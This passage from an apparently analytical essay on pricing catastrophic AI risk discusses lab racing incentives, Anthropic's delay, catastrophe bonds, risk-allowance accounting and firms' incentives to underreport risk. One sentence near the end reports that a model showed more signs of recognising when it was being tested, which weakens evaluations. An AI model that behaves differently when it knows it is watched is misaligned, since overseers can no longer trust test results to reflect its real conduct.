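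The commentary also questions whether outsiders can check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, since false statements in it carry legal risk. But smaller experiments continue in the meantime, so development will slip by less than six weeks.

### How racing distorts the price

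Part of what a company loses by waiting goes to its rivals. That part is a loss to the company but not to society, so X is a poor measure of society's loss from a delay. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the laboratories would all do better if they cooperated but each gains by defecting.

Gan quantifies this in his study of competition. Three laboratories race through the AI Futures Project's 18-month takeoff, and a catastrophe at any of them would put all three out of business. If none occurs, they compete for a commercial prize. A laboratory that arrives a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

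In this scenario, a racing laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if delaying all three laboratories by a month would remove at least 8.3 points of cumulative hazard. Under a rule that binds all three, 0.25 points would be enough.

| Reason to avoid delay | Points of hazard per month |
|---|---|
| Later benefits count for less | 0.25 |
| Each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds | 0.50 |
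| A head start improves the chance of winning the prize | 7.5 |

The 7.5 comes from an assumed pace, not a measurement of real competition. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half of their compute into research, calculates how much hazard another month would remove at that pace, and attributes to the prize whatever the other two reasons don't explain. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the total falls from 8.3 to 1.7 points. If that risk is below about 12 percent, no prize can explain the assumed pace.

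A laboratory that waits alone removes only its own third of the hazard, so each month of delay would need to avoid 2.75 points of risk to be worthwhile for it. Suppose its business is worth $1 trillion. A month's delay then costs it $27.5 billion, of which $25 billion is the lost chance of winning the prize and $2.5 billion comes from everything arriving later. Suppose the delay would avoid 0.5 points and the true price of risk is $20 billion a point. Leaving aside what customers lose, the delay costs society $2.5 billion and avoids risk worth $10 billion, so the laboratory ought to wait. But it would gain only $5 billion from its own business's better chance of survival, so it goes ahead.

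Racing can make an observer's estimate of the price of risk too low or too high. An observer who counted only the $2.5 billion would conclude that the price is at most $5 billion a point, a quarter of its true value. If the laboratory did wait, for example out of concern for other people, an observer who counted the full $27.5 billion would conclude that the price is at least $55 billion a point, almost three times its true value.

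The same calculation applies to Anthropic's six-week delay. In Gan's main scenario, a laboratory would delay all its development by six weeks only if that removed at least about 3.8 points of its own hazard. If Anthropic's delay removes less, the real race is weaker than the modelled one, the delay sets the company back by less than six weeks, or the company cares about more than its own business.

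The number of percentage points of risk a laboratory avoids by slowing down also depends on its rivals. If one of the three laboratories in Gan's model slows to the pace that would be best for all three, the others cut the share of compute they spend on research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, but it would fall to 6 percent if all three adopted that pace. Rivals could instead speed up if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of their business.

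A slowdown that binds every company would make the loss from delay easier to measure, because no company would lose ground to another. After Anthropic temporarily changed its pace in August, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", as Fortune (2026) reports. Amodei now wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Under that rule, the companies' losses would be closer to society's. Gan finds that publishing all capability research immediately would also end the race, but late or incomplete publication would bring part of it back.

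Even a correct reading of the costs may not explain why companies slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety improves at a fixed speed. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low enough, both firms race, and if it is high enough, racing is no longer stable. In between, either racing or restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A change from racing to restraint could therefore happen just because the firms have started to trust each other. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until release.

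### Insurance premiums and catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond lets a company pass the cost of a rare disaster to investors. Investors put up money as collateral and receive a yearly payment, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers proposes such bonds for AI developers. It estimates that investors would lose 2 percent of the collateral in an average year and would demand an extra four to six times that amount for the uncertainty, so developers would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. Five laboratories each paying $10 million a year could support $350 million to $500 million of collateral.

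Investors would want the extra 8 to 12 percent even without an allowance, because there is no record of such disasters and an AI disaster would probably hurt their other investments at the same time. The extra is therefore not a scarcity rent. There is also no reason for it to grow at the discount rate, since a year's premium buys a year's cover and a company can't save unused cover for later.

Insurers can price only losses that would leave someone to make a claim. By Jones's figures, the lives of all Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, nearly seven million times the largest collateral in the proposal.

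The bonds could still provide useful information about danger. Developers with worse safety records, as measured by an independent index, would pay a higher rate. Some bonds might pay out on a warning sign, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set limit, so their price would reflect how likely investors think that event is. Converting that likelihood into points of catastrophic risk would require knowing how often such an event leads to a catastrophe. AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds, the risk might be higher than developers assumed, but investors might just dislike an unfamiliar product.

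*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that underwriters face a more basic problem because they can't list everything that could go wrong. It proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that underwriters separately estimate how likely and costly each one is. American insurers already do this for terrorism. One official exercise asks them to estimate their losses from a bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Similar estimates for AI could supply some of the missing figures for d. But premiums might rise whenever the team thought of a new disaster, even if the world was no more dangerous and the allowance no scarcer.

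### The remaining balance

If a regulator published how many points were left and how fast companies were using them, an observer would know the quantity of risk but not its value. Two hypothetical societies each have 1 point left and a discount rate of 5 percent. In the first, demand is as in the earlier example but grows by 3 percent a year. In the second, demand doesn't grow, and companies would use only half as much risk at any price.

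| | Growing demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Points left | 1 | 1 |
| Draw (points a year) | 0.077 | 0.070 |
| Years until exhaustion | 24 | 24 |
| Price ($ billion a point) | 61.7 | 30.2 |

The published accounts of the two societies would look almost the same, although risk is worth twice as much in the first. A slow draw may mean that the regulator is saving points for valuable releases or that companies have few projects worth the risk. Nobody publishes a balance or a total draw today.

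### Separating scarcity from the value of survival

Any price inferred from safety spending or delays is the value of survival plus the scarcity rent. Subtracting an estimate of the value of survival gives an unreliable figure for the rent when the rent is small. In the earlier example with an allowance of half a point, survival was worth $80 billion a point and the rent started at $4.4 billion. A 10 percent error in the value of survival would be $8 billion, nearly twice the rent.

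A better way is to watch how the price reacts when the regulator unexpectedly changes the allowance, since this changes the rent but hardly affects the value of survival. In the same example, cutting the allowance from 1 point to 0.9 leaves the price at $80 billion, which shows the allowance wasn't binding. Cutting it from 1 point to 0.5 raises the price to $84.4 billion, and the $4.4 billion increase is the rent. News that makes the future more valuable, such as a cure for ageing, would instead raise the value of survival.

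Spending to reduce AI risk can also be compared with spending on dangers outside the allowance. Preventing a deadly pandemic also makes survival more likely, but a natural pandemic doesn't use up the allowance for AI risk. A consistent government would therefore spend up to $80 billion to avoid a point of pandemic risk and up to $84.4 billion to avoid a point of AI risk. The $4.4 billion difference would be the rent. Real governments are probably not that consistent, so a large difference might show only that they neglect one of the dangers.

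None of this would be necessary if the regulator charged separately for the value of survival, because the permit price would then equal the scarcity rent. But if that charge were too low, the permit price would include part of the value of survival, and the risk allowance would look scarcer than it is.

### Why a rising price encourages false reports

A company that reports a smaller draw than its model uses avoids paying for the points it hides, so its incentive to underreport grows as fast as the price. In the example where the price starts at $44.9 billion a point and grows by 5 percent a year, hiding 0.1 points saves $4.5 billion at the start, $7.4 billion in year 10 and $9.5 billion in year 15.

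Suppose the regulator catches a tenth of false reports and fines the company $50 billion each time, so a false report costs $5 billion on average. This deters companies at first, but after about two years the price of risk passes $50 billion a point and hiding 0.1 points becomes profitable. The fine therefore has to rise with the price. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, it must be at least ten times the charge avoided, which some companies might be unable to pay. Christoph recommends random audits and escalating penalties. For a risk allowance, the penalties would have to escalate with the price of risk as well as with repeated offences.

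Widespread false reporting also makes the price misleading. If every company reports only half the risk it takes, a 1-point allowance permits 2 points of risk. The true price of risk starts at $30.2 billion a point instead of $44.9 billion, but each reported point covers two real ones, so permits sell for $60.4 billion per reported point. An observer would see the price rise by a third and conclude that risk had become scarcer, when society was taking twice as much of it.

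Companies already supply most of the figures a regulator would depend on. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that laboratories demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. It would base those levels mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Good test results may also be weaker evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra behaves in use, because it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested.

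Independent assessors with the same access as employees could check reports before the price gets high, and Amodei wants the law to require them. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in autumn 2026, so a company can allow such access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but a regulator would need to know how much hazard the models add.
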